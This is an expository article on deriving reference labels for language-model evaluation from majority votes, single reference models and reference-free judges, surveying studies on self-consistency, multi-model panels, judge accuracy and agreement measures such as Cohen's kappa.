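# Majority-vote and model-generated answers as reference labels for evaluating language models

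## What a reference label does and how a model can supply one

Evaluators usually measure a language model by giving it questions and counting how many of its answers match the reference labels, which are the answers they treat as correct. Traditionally, a person has written or checked each label. When there are too many questions or experts are too expensive, evaluators often get the labels from language models instead. They take the answer that most models give, or the answer of one strong model, and grade other models against it.

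In a school math problem, someone buys five copies of a novel at 20 dollars each, three history books at 30 dollars each and two philosophy books at 45 dollars each. A language model gives the total cost as 295 dollars. The answer looks plausible, and an evaluator can mark it wrong only by knowing, from some source, that the correct total is 280 dollars.

The model under test is the *candidate*, and its 295 is the *candidate answer*. The 280 is the *reference answer*, or reference label. A *human-verified label* is a reference answer, or a verdict on a candidate answer, that a competent person has written or checked. A short program could compare the answers if every candidate wrote a bare number. But one writes "280 dollars" and another puts the figure in the middle of a paragraph, so evaluators commonly give the comparison to a second language model, the *judge*. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*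 (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines such a judge as a function that takes the thing under evaluation and any context the evaluator supplies, and returns a verdict. The context may or may not include the reference answer.

A judge's job is fairly easy when it has a reference answer. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the model Nemotron-Super-v1.5 received the question, the candidate answer and the reference answer, and decided whether the candidate was correct. Eleven people then graded a random sample, producing 3,212 annotations, and agreed with the model 97.5% of the time on average. Some judges use finer grades than correct and incorrect. In *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall, one question is about the heating value of coal coke, and the reference is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as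 incorrect.

This process gives the candidate a *proxy score* rather than its true score, and the proxy score depends on the reference as well as the candidate. In an example from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), the model Llama assigned topic labels to 200 quotations. Its labels were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of a model's labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds. Llama's average F1 was .44 against the majority label of five human annotators, but the same output scored .62 against GPT-4's labels.

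Human labels are the usual standard, but they are slow and expensive to make. Expert review of the 9,430 scoring criteria in one benchmark of research reports took more than 400 hours, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). A label can also remain uncertain after a person has checked it. In *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026), an expert reviewer relabelled 2,628 prompts in six languages and disagreed with the original labels on 22% of them.

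### Three substitutes for the human label

Language models can replace the human labeller in three ways, which cost different amounts and fail for different reasons. They are easy to confuse because a model supplies the label in each.

To get a *majority label*, the evaluator asks one model the same question several times, or asks several models, and takes the most frequent answer. If ten samples give 280 seven times, 295 twice and 270 once, the majority label is 280 and the *agreement share* is 70%. This requires ten answers per question instead of one, and a way to recognise that "280" and "280 dollars" are the same vote. The method assumes that mistakes are spread across different answers. A wrong answer wins only if it gets more votes than the right one, which is most likely to happen when there is a *shared error*, meaning that several samples or models give the same wrong answer.

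*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) had four models read the direction of symbols on eye charts and used their pooled majority label in place of the answer key. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning mode, agreement with the majority had a correlation of 0.998 with real accuracy. Each combination's own votes counted toward the majority, which probably raised the correlation. On one chart, every symbol pointed right, and the models tended to answer "right" whichever way a symbol pointed. The majority label was therefore correct on that chart because of a bias that would make it wrong on a chart with symbols pointing other ways.

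Using a single answer from a *reference model* takes less compute than a majority vote. The model answers each question once, and the evaluator stores the answers and grades every later candidate against them. But the evaluator has to trust the reference model more, because each label depends on one answer. If the reference model had answered 295 in the bookstore problem, a candidate with the correct total would lose the point and a candidate that made the same mistake would gain it. This matters most when the candidate is stronger than the reference model.

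The evaluator can also do without a label and ask a judge for its *verdict with no reference*. *VerifyBench* (2025) contains a typical prompt of this kind, which gives the judge a maths problem and a proposed solution and asks for a final yes or no. With twenty candidates and 1,000 questions, this saves only the one-time work of producing 1,000 labels, because the judge must still give 20,000 verdicts. The method assumes that the judge can tell right from wrong unaided. It also makes errors harder to fix. The evaluator can correct a wrong reference answer by editing one line in a file, but can't look up the judge's standard and correct it. Without a reference, the judge may also go wrong on the same question in different ways for different candidates.

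### The answer the judge has not written down

A judge with no reference still needs a standard, and *SAGE* (2025) locates it in the knowledge that training left in the judge's weights. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn the idea into a small mathematical model. The judge works out its own answer to the question and accepts the candidate answer if the two match. Let c be the probability that the judge's own answer is correct, and k the number of possible answers. Suppose also that the judge's answer does not depend on the candidate's, and that when the judge is wrong it lands on each of the k − 1 wrong answers equally often. Then:

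- the judge accepts a correct candidate answer with probability c;
- the judge accepts a wrong one with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1).

With four options and a judge that is right 60% of the time, those probabilities are 60% and about 13%. If the judge is right only 25% of the time, the same as guessing, both probabilities are 25% and the verdict carries no information.

Chen and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet as the judge. They measured how often the judge scored a correct answer above a wrong one to the same question, where 0.5 is chance. On five-option research mathematics, Sonnet solved 26.7% of the problems by itself, not far above the 20% expected from guessing, and its rate as a judge was 0.489. On factual questions with free-text answers, it solved 56.7% and its rate as a judge was 0.735. Both rates are below the formula's ceilings of 0.542 and 0.783. One result exceeded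 its ceiling (Claude Haiku on graduate science questions, 0.794 against 0.694), but that measurement mixed easy and hard questions, which can inflate the figure.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge limits to their model. Checking is sometimes easier than solving, so a judge may accept wrong answers less often than the formula predicts. For example, it can reject a probability of 1.4 without knowing the right value. But a judge and a candidate with similar training may tend toward the same wrong answer, and then the judge accepts it more often than predicted.

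The unwritten answer is also unstable, because the judge produces it while it can see the candidate's answer. The bookstore problem comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 saw two answers to it, 115 and 295 dollars. GPT-4 correctly calculated the three subtotals as 100, 90 and 90, but added them up to 295 and endorsed the second answer. When GPT-4 got the problem on its own, it answered 280.

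Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found the same weakness on a larger scale, with eleven judge models. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the judges' F1 was 86 to 91% on questions they had answered correctly themselves and 33 to 55% on the rest. Part of this gap arises because judges tend to label answers "correct", which helps their scores when the candidate is right, so the gap is weaker evidence than it appears that judging depends on solving. Once Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the candidate was right, the correlation between solving a question and judging it well fell below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. They then had each judge answer first and put that answer into the judging prompt as a reference. The correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 combinations.

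These results are consistent with those of Chen and colleagues if we read the formula as an upper limit. A judge can't reliably grade questions it can't solve, and it may well misgrade questions it can solve. Having the judge write down its answer removes much of the second problem but not the first, because that answer then serves as the reference, including any mistakes in it.

A sound reference can make a strong judge much more accurate. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) computed the answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells from 45,441 device records, and had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 4,530 candidate answers. With the computed answer in the prompt, Opus accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 2.3% of the correct ones. Without it, Opus accepted 11.1% and rejected 30.7%. Passages from the literature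 hardly helped (8.9% and 33.2%), which is unsurprising, since eight passages cannot contain the median of hundreds of devices. These questions are close to a worst case for a judge working from memory, but a smaller comparison on more general questions also found that the reference helped. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 on TruthfulQA benchmark items fell from 0.950 to 0.625 without the reference.

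### Where model-made labels come from, and where evaluators use them

Before language models, researchers who needed labels for large sets of text paid several people to label each item and kept the majority's choice. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), on harmful election posts, still does this with three annotators per post and describes it as common practice for subjective tasks. Voting reduces the effect of individual mistakes, whether the voters are people or models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), taking the majority of three human coders raised agreement between people and models by 0.08 on average, and taking the majority of the models raised it by 0.07 (on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) applies nearly the same procedure to eleven language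 models. It counts every model's vote equally, on the grounds that a plain majority needs no training data and that, in earlier annotation research, it did better than more elaborate statistical methods for groups of ten to twenty fairly good annotators.

Zheng and colleagues were early users of model-written references. Their MT-Bench (2023) has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories, and GPT-4 graded the answers. After failures like the one in the bookstore example, they had GPT-4 answer maths and reasoning questions independently, then gave it those answers as references for grading. They tested this on ten maths questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders, which made 20 cases. GPT-4 judged an incorrect answer to be correct in 14 cases with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and in 3 with the reference. The method spread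 even though the test was small and any mistake in GPT-4's own answer became part of the reference.

The benchmark in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) has 57,750 questions with model-generated answers, none of them verified by humans. To address the concern about circularity, Naser and colleagues averaged the scores of several judges, used models from different companies and analysed where the leading models agree. From this they estimated the risk of invented content at no more than 1.7%. That bound depends on the assumption that the leading models do not share errors.

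A model-written reference can also serve as a standard for comparing quality, without being treated as the truth. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 100 research tasks from experts and took its reference reports from the April 2025 version of Google's Gemini Deep Research. It used references because judges that scored reports one at a time gave nearly all of them high marks. Its judge scores the candidate's report and the reference side by side, and the final score is the candidate's points divided by the sum of both reports' points, so a report that scores the same as the reference gets 50%. *FS-Researcher* (2026) follows the same recommended setup, and the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, from September 2026, still uses the April 2025 reports.

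Labels are not model-made in this sense just because a model helped make the benchmark. An automated agent wrote the 6,000 questions of *AA-Omniscience*, but it took the facts from published sources, so an evaluator who doubts a label can check it against the source.

### Measuring agreement

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct. It applies to a candidate's answers, where it is the true score, and equally to a set of reference labels. To find out how good a judge is, an evaluator compares its verdicts with human ones on the same answers. Suppose a judge and a human expert each grade 100 candidate answers:

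| | Human accepts | Human rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 65 | 10 | 75 |
| **Judge rejects** | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of answers on which the two graders give the same verdict, here (65 + 20)/100, or 85%. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, here 10 of the 30 that the human rejected, or about 33%. The *false negative rate* is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, here 5 of the 70 that the human accepted, or about 7%. Raw agreement alone doesn't show that this judge is far too lenient with wrong answers. The proxy score is 75% and, if the human is right throughout, the true score is 70%. The *judge bias* for this candidate is the difference between the two scores, 5 points.

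Raw agreement also flatters a judge because two graders who accept most answers will often coincide by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. The judge accepts 75% of the answers and the human 70%, so if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other they would both accept 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of the time and both reject 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, 60%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was available beyond chance:

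kappa = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. The correction for chance depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, so the same raw agreement can give different kappas. Without a reference, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the computed answers of Han and colleagues 84.9% of the time, almost the same as the figure in the table, but its kappa was 0.557. Only 20.4% of the candidate answers were correct, and two graders who both rejected most of them would agree by chance about 66% of the time. With the reference, its kappa was 0.982. The much smaller Qwen3-14B, judging without a reference, had a raw agreement of 55.2% and a kappa of 0.087, so its verdicts were barely better than chance.

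A proxy score can be accurate even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. When Opus graded with retrieved passages instead of the reference, its verdicts gave an overall accuracy of 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%. It had marked a third of the correct answers wrong and nearly 9% of the wrong answers correct, but the two kinds of error almost cancelled out because wrong answers were about four times as common.

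## Taking the majority of several answers from one model

The simplest way to get a majority label is to ask one model the same question many times and take the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and called it *self-consistency*. They used it to improve answers, but the same procedure can produce reference labels. Models had usually written one line of reasoning, choosing the most likely next word at each step. Wang and colleagues instead drew 40 lines of reasoning with some randomness and kept the most common final answer. They expected correct reasoning to reach the same answer even when the steps differed, and mistakes to lead to many different answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

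### From samples to a label

1. Send the model the question k times, as separate requests, at a temperature above zero. The temperature sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, and at zero the k responses would be nearly identical. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model.
2. Extract the final answer from each response.
3. Merge answers that have the same value, such as 0.5 and 1/2.
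4. Count the votes. The most frequent answer becomes the label, even if it has less than half of them.
5. Break any tie by a rule chosen beforehand.
6. Record the agreement share next to the label.

The requests have to be separate because the method relies on different attempts making different mistakes. Reading a model's current answer at several points in one line of reasoning takes less compute, but those answers share most of the reasoning that led to them. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) points out that a mistake in that shared reasoning makes them all wrong.

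Answers are easy to extract if the prompt asks for a fixed closing phrase. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after "The answer is". Some responses still contain no usable answer, and the evaluator must decide how to handle them. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, dropped them before voting, which removed 0.5% of one model's responses and 1.4% of another's. This decision affects the measured agreement more when unusable responses are common. If four of ten responses are unusable and five of the other six agree, the most common answer makes up 83% of usable answers but 50% of all responses. Responses that match none of the options on a multiple-choice test can also inflate the number of distinct answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that one model seemed to give 20 different answers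 on a four-option test until the analysis excluded such responses.

Merging equivalent answers can change which answer wins. Suppose ten samples give 0.5 three times, 1/2 three times and 0.25 four times. A program that compares strings picks 0.25. After 0.5 and 1/2 are merged, 0.5 wins with an agreement share of 60%.

Giving more weight to answers in which the model is more confident has not helped much. When Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's answers by their probability under the model, adjusted for length, accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for an unweighted vote. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods with eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than an unweighted vote. The weighted and unweighted votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time.

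Ties are more common when there are many possible answers. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found ties in 7.5% of 50-sample votes on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999, and in 0.8% on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options. They settled ties by taking the lowest of the tied answers, and choosing at random instead hardly changed their results. When the votes are used as labels, a tie is a reason to flag the item, whichever rule settles it. If there are only two options, an odd k avoids ties, and an even k brings no benefit. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that, with fair tie-breaking, six votes are exactly as accurate as five.

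### Free-text answers

Wang and colleagues restricted self-consistency to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, but noted that it could extend to free text if there were a good way to tell whether two answers agree. Merging free-text answers requires judging whether they mean the same thing, and usually a language model does this. One simple procedure compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, adds it to the group that matches, and starts a new group if none does. The evaluator then picks one answer from the largest group as the reference.

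Having to compare answers before counting them adds a source of error that doesn't arise when the answers are numbers or letters. If the comparison is too strict, it splits the votes for the right answer among several small groups. If it is too loose, it puts different answers together and overstates the agreement share. Sometimes there is no correct way to group the answers. Suppose a question asks when a ship sank, and the samples say "1912", "April 1912" and "May 1912". The first answer is compatible with both of the others, but they contradict each other, so the groups depend on the order in which the answers are compared.

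The evaluator can prevent much of this by asking for the month and year, or by having the model end a long response with a short answer and counting only that answer. This works less well when the answer is an explanation or a report, because two samples may agree on the main claim and differ on everything else. For free text, the share of samples that agree therefore means little unless the evaluator also says what counted as the same answer.

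### Why more samples stop helping

Taking more samples gives a better estimate of the model's most likely answer, but doesn't make that answer more likely to be true. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, state formally that the vote settles on the model's most likely answer as the number of samples grows. With enough samples, the label will almost certainly be correct if that answer is correct, and almost certainly be wrong if some wrong answer is even slightly more likely than the correct one.

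Suppose every question in a set has two options. On 60% of the questions, each sample is right with probability 0.8, and on the other 40% with probability 0.2. With five samples, the label is correct if at least three of them are. On the easier questions this has a probability of

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942,

and on the harder ones it is 1 − 0.942 = 0.058. Overall accuracy is 0.6 × 0.942 + 0.4 × 0.058, or 58.8%.

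| Samples per question | Correct labels, easier questions | Correct labels, harder questions | Correct labels, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 57.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 5.8% | 58.8% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 59.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

Most of the possible gain in accuracy comes by the fifth sample, and accuracy never exceeds 60%, however many samples are taken. The agreement share doesn't help identify wrong answers either. With many samples it approaches 80% on every question, because the model prefers the wrong option on the harder questions as strongly as it prefers the right one on the easier questions.

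With other probabilities, more samples can make the labels worse. If half the questions have a success probability of 0.9 and half have 0.4, accuracy is 65.0% with one sample, 66.2% with three and 65.4% with five, and falls toward 50% as more are added. After three samples, accuracy on the easier questions can barely rise, while accuracy on the harder ones keeps falling. Chen, Davis and colleagues observed this rise and fall with GPT-3.5 on high-school physics questions.

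When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with a small share of the votes, so voting can help far more than in the two-option example. *RoiRL* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Vasile, 2025), which uses majority labels as a training signal, tested a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 100 competition problems. Accuracy was 23.9% for single samples, 52% for the majority of ten samples, and 68% for the majority of 128. Most single samples were wrong, but the wrong answers were scattered. Voting did not help another model in the paper, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which scored zero on the 2024 AIME problems with both one sample and 128.

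Majority voting works less well on hard multiple-choice questions, because question writers make the wrong options tempting. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, yet it made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions. Large gains on a few questions outweighed smaller losses on many. For Llama-3-8B, voting made a correct answer less likely on 65.7% of the questions, though that model was barely better than guessing even without voting.

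Choosing a different answer from the same samples can correct a wrong majority label only if the right answer is among them. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems, with 16 samples for each vote. The majority label was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the samples included the right answer in only 43% of cases, so even perfect selection would have left more than half of the wrong labels uncorrected.

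Ma and Zhang then drew eight more responses from the same model, and replaced the label if enough of them agreed on a different answer. This seldom changed anything, and never did when seven of the eight had to agree. Asking the same model for eight computer programs and running them worked better. When at least six programs had to agree on a new answer, the method corrected about 2.6 wrong labels per 100 and spoiled no correct ones. The experiment can't show whether running the code caused the improvement, but for computable questions, using eight requests to try a different method seems better than using them for more votes.

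### Ding's audit of the agreement share

An evaluator who can't make the labels more accurate may still hope to use the agreement share to tell which ones to trust. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026) tested this with 265,000 samples. Fifty-three graduate students ran models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on overlapping selections of GPQA Diamond and AIME questions, drawing 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. Each student compared two conditions on the same questions: the smallest model (nano) with the middle one (mini), mini with and without an instruction to reason step by step, or mini with the full GPT-4.1. The results on GPQA Diamond were as follows.

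| Comparison | Condition | Correct labels | Labels with an agreement share of 80% or more | Share of those that were wrong | Correlation of agreement with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
| | mini | 51% | 67% | 43% | 0.30 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | mini, without | 52% | 59% | 39% | 0.26 |
| | mini, with | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |
| Middle and largest model | mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
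| | GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

The correlations are rank correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that higher agreement always goes with correctness. They were higher on AIME, ranging from 0.31 to 0.59. Across both tests, all the correlations were positive but none was strong, and the lowest was 0.20.

GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other the most, but its labels were no more accurate than mini's. Its labels with an agreement share of at least 80% were right 52% of the time, compared with 48% for all its labels, so discarding the rest would have raised accuracy by only 4 percentage points. The same filter raised mini's accuracy by 12 points on the same questions. Ding suggests that training after the initial language modelling may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more accurate, but the audit doesn't test this.

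*Chain-of-thought prompting*, the instruction to reason step by step, clearly improved mini's answers, with individual samples right about 7 percentage points more often on both tests. It less clearly made the agreement share more informative. The correlation on GPQA rose from 0.26 to 0.38, but the uncertainty range just includes no change, and the correlation on AIME barely moved. The table does show a practical benefit. The same proportion of labels passed the 80% threshold with and without reasoning, but 28% of the passing labels were wrong with reasoning, compared with 39% without it.

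Many of the errors persisted across different prompts. Each student wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, the model's repeated answers strongly agreed on a wrong answer for every student who ran the question. Some of these questions may be faulty, since Ding found a few questions that looked ambiguous or had a doubtful official answer.

Part of the agreement came from the position of the options. A model that favours a certain letter when unsure will give that letter repeatedly if the options are in the same order for all 50 samples. Ding repeated the sampling on 48 GPQA questions with the options in two random orders. The accuracy of mini's majority labels fell from 50% to 29%, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. The size of these drops is uncertain with so few questions, but only 35% of mini's labels and 56% of GPT-4.1's kept the same option text in every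 order. An evaluator can guard against this by giving each sample a different order and counting votes by text instead of letter. The precaution may matter less for stronger models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance test, and the accuracy of five large reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, changed by at most 0.3 points.

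Ding also ran a smaller check on three of Anthropic's models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. For the largest, Claude Opus 4.7, at least 80% of the samples agreed on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those labels were wrong. The mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate overall (63% against 58%), and only 20% of its high-agreement labels were wrong. The pattern resembles the one for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, though 48 questions are too few to establish a five-point difference in accuracy. Some of the Claude models' errors matched GPT-4.1's, which is relevant to voting across different models.

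The students in the main audit may have shared code, and they didn't record which dated version of each model they used. Ding later compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini again on 48 questions, using known versions of both models from April 2025. The two were equally accurate, and GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more often (89% against 82% on average), but the sample was too small to confirm that this agreement was less informative. GPQA was also very hard for the GPT-4.1 models, which answer without the long internal reasoning of newer ones. The 48% error rate at high agreement was measured for one model on that test, so it may not hold for other models or easier tests.

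### Reasoning models and stronger models

Reasoning changes how often a model errs, and it also makes the model's wrong answers more likely to match each other. Althoubi isolated this effect with two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights. Althoubi sampled eight answers per question on five benchmarks and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question were identical. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, it rose from 61% to 74%.

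By itself, that would make majority labels worse, because voting can only remove mistakes that differ from one another. But reasoning also made mistakes rarer, cutting the average share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right from 37% to 14%. On the MATH-500 benchmark the two effects cancelled out, and voting removed about a quarter of the single-sample errors for reasoning and non-reasoning models alike. An evaluator who turns reasoning on can expect fewer wrong labels, but the remaining wrong labels will have received more votes.

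As single answers improve, voting has fewer errors to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that gains on newer models level off after a few samples and sometimes turn into losses, while the cost rises with every sample. In Ku's experiment, a majority of five raised the accuracy of the large reasoning models by only 0.7 to 1.7 points. All five samples agreed on 92 to 95% of the questions, and when a model's label was wrong, all five had usually given the same wrong answer. GPT-5 gained the most, from 97.3% to 99.0%. However, it had scored 98.8% with single answers in an earlier run on the same questions, so much of the gain may reflect an unlucky first sample.

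Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two models newer than Ku's, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 800 finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They varied each prompt instead of resampling it, for example by rewording the question, translating it, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. The models were right more than 90% of the time, but 60% of their errors had a consistency score of 0.8 or more. In 78% of these consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

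### What an agreement threshold is good for

One safe use of the agreement share is to decide when to stop sampling. If the first several answers agree, more samples will rarely change the label. In a simulation on the stored samples, Ding found that stopping at a consensus took about 20 samples per question instead of 50 and produced the same error rate.

Evaluators can also use the agreement share to sort labels for checking. Figures from Zhang, Gondara and Novikova show how well this works for two accurate models, with each observation being one question under one kind of change.

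| Consistency score | Observations | Wrong | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | 2,378 | 33.7% | 40% |
| 0.8 or more | 20,792 | 5.8% | 60% |

A person who checked only the low-consistency answers would find 40% of the errors by reviewing about a tenth of the answers. Roughly one in three of the answers they checked would be wrong, compared with one in twelve if they chose answers at random.

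Agreement share separates correct from incorrect answers less well on harder material. One way to measure this is how often a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher agreement share than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where chance is 50%. Althoubi's figures for Qwen3 with reasoning on were between 81% and 94%. Zhang, Tang and colleagues found 61% to 85% for the GPT-4.1 models in Ding's data. When a model is close to guessing, agreement share may not separate them at all. In Bahuguna's study, Llama-3-8B was right on 30% of the questions where its agreement share was below one half, and on 29% of those where it was at least three quarters.

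No agreement threshold can guarantee that a label is correct. Among answers with more than 80% agreement, the error rate was 5.8% in the finance test and 48% for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, and an evaluator can't tell from the votes which situation applies. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found more than half of all the errors in the finance test among answers with perfect consistency. Checking only low-agreement items would miss these errors, so measuring the labels' accuracy also requires checking some items on which the samples agreed.

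## Taking the majority of several different models

Resampling one model can't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. A different model may not make that mistake, so evaluators often take the majority label from several models. The argument for doing this dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers. If the voters err independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then the probability that the majority is right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

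Five independent voters who are each right 70% of the time give a correct majority about 84% of the time, by the same calculation as for five samples of one model. Nine such voters would reach 90%, and fifteen would reach 95%. Voting still lowers accuracy when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

Independence means that one voter's mistake on a question doesn't make another voter's mistake more likely. Five copies of a model that always answered alike would not be independent at all, so their majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as one copy. Different language models fall between these extremes because they learn from much of the same text and find some of the same questions hard.

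### Liu's panel of four models

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested a panel of four models from different companies: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solved every problem once, without seeing the others' work. In the main experiment, Qwen also generated twelve solutions per problem, and Liu compared four ways of choosing one of them:

- Self-consistency took Qwen's most common answer.
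- In self-scoring, Qwen rated each of its own solutions from 0 to 10, and the highest rating won.
- The panel method took the solution whose answer the most panel members had also reached.
- The *oracle* took a correct solution whenever there was one, which is the best that any method of choosing could do.

| Test | Problems | Self-consistency | Self-scoring | Panel | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
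| AIME-2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME-2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

On AIME-2024, Qwen found the right answer at least once for 17 of the 30 problems. The panel selected it for all 17, and self-consistency selected it for 11. On GPQA, the panel gained only 2.6 points of a possible 19.7, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

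The improvement in the table may come from the other panel members being better than Qwen rather than from variety. Liu therefore also compared panels with the same average accuracy. Some consisted of one model sampled two, three or four times, and others of two, three or four different models answering once each. On AIME-2024 the mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate. On AIME-2025 and GPQA the difference was between −0.8 and 3.6 points. The clear evidence that variety itself helps therefore comes only from AIME-2024, which has 30 problems, so 12.5 points is about four answers.

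Most of the error correlation also remained when the voters were different models. This correlation is 1 if two voters are always wrong on the same questions and 0 if their errors are unrelated. It averaged 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 for models from different families.

An evaluator who needs labels would use the panel's majority answer instead of choosing among Qwen's solutions. On AIME-2024, that answer was right 70.0% of the time, versus 43.3% for the majority answer of 32 Qwen samples. The result depended heavily on which models were in the panel. Without Claude or Kimi, accuracy fell to 50%, and without Qwen or DeepSeek, it rose to 77%. Liu acknowledges that the vote doesn't beat the strongest member when members differ greatly in strength.

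On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, all four models agreed on 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of those unanimous answers were correct. On GPQA, only 76.9% of unanimous answers were correct. An evaluator can save money by querying two models first and the other two only if the first two disagree. On MATH-500, this matched the full panel's accuracy of 95.6% with an average of 2.2 requests per problem instead of four.

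### The chance that every model gives the same wrong answer

Evaluators can't detect an error from the votes if the whole panel makes it. Liu derives a formula for how often this happens, from four quantities:

- M is the number of models.
- a is their average accuracy.
- ρ is the correlation between their errors.
- s is the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the most popular wrong answer.

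The formula represents shared difficulty by letting the probability of a correct answer vary from question to question around the average a. When ρ is high, the questions divide sharply into ones that nearly every model gets right and ones that nearly every model gets wrong. With k = 1/ρ − 1, the probability that all M models give the same wrong answer is

s^M × (1−a)k/k × ((1−a)k + 1)/(k + 1) × … × ((1−a)k + M − 1)/(k + M − 1).

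The first fraction is the probability that one model is wrong, the second is the probability that another model is wrong given that the first model is, and so on.

If three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. With s = 0.6, all three then give the popular wrong answer with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so this undetectable error occurs about 0.6% of the time. If the error correlation is 0.4, then k = 1.5 and the three fractions are 0.30, 0.58 and 0.70. Their product is 0.122, and multiplying by 0.216 gives 2.6%, more than four times the rate with independent errors.

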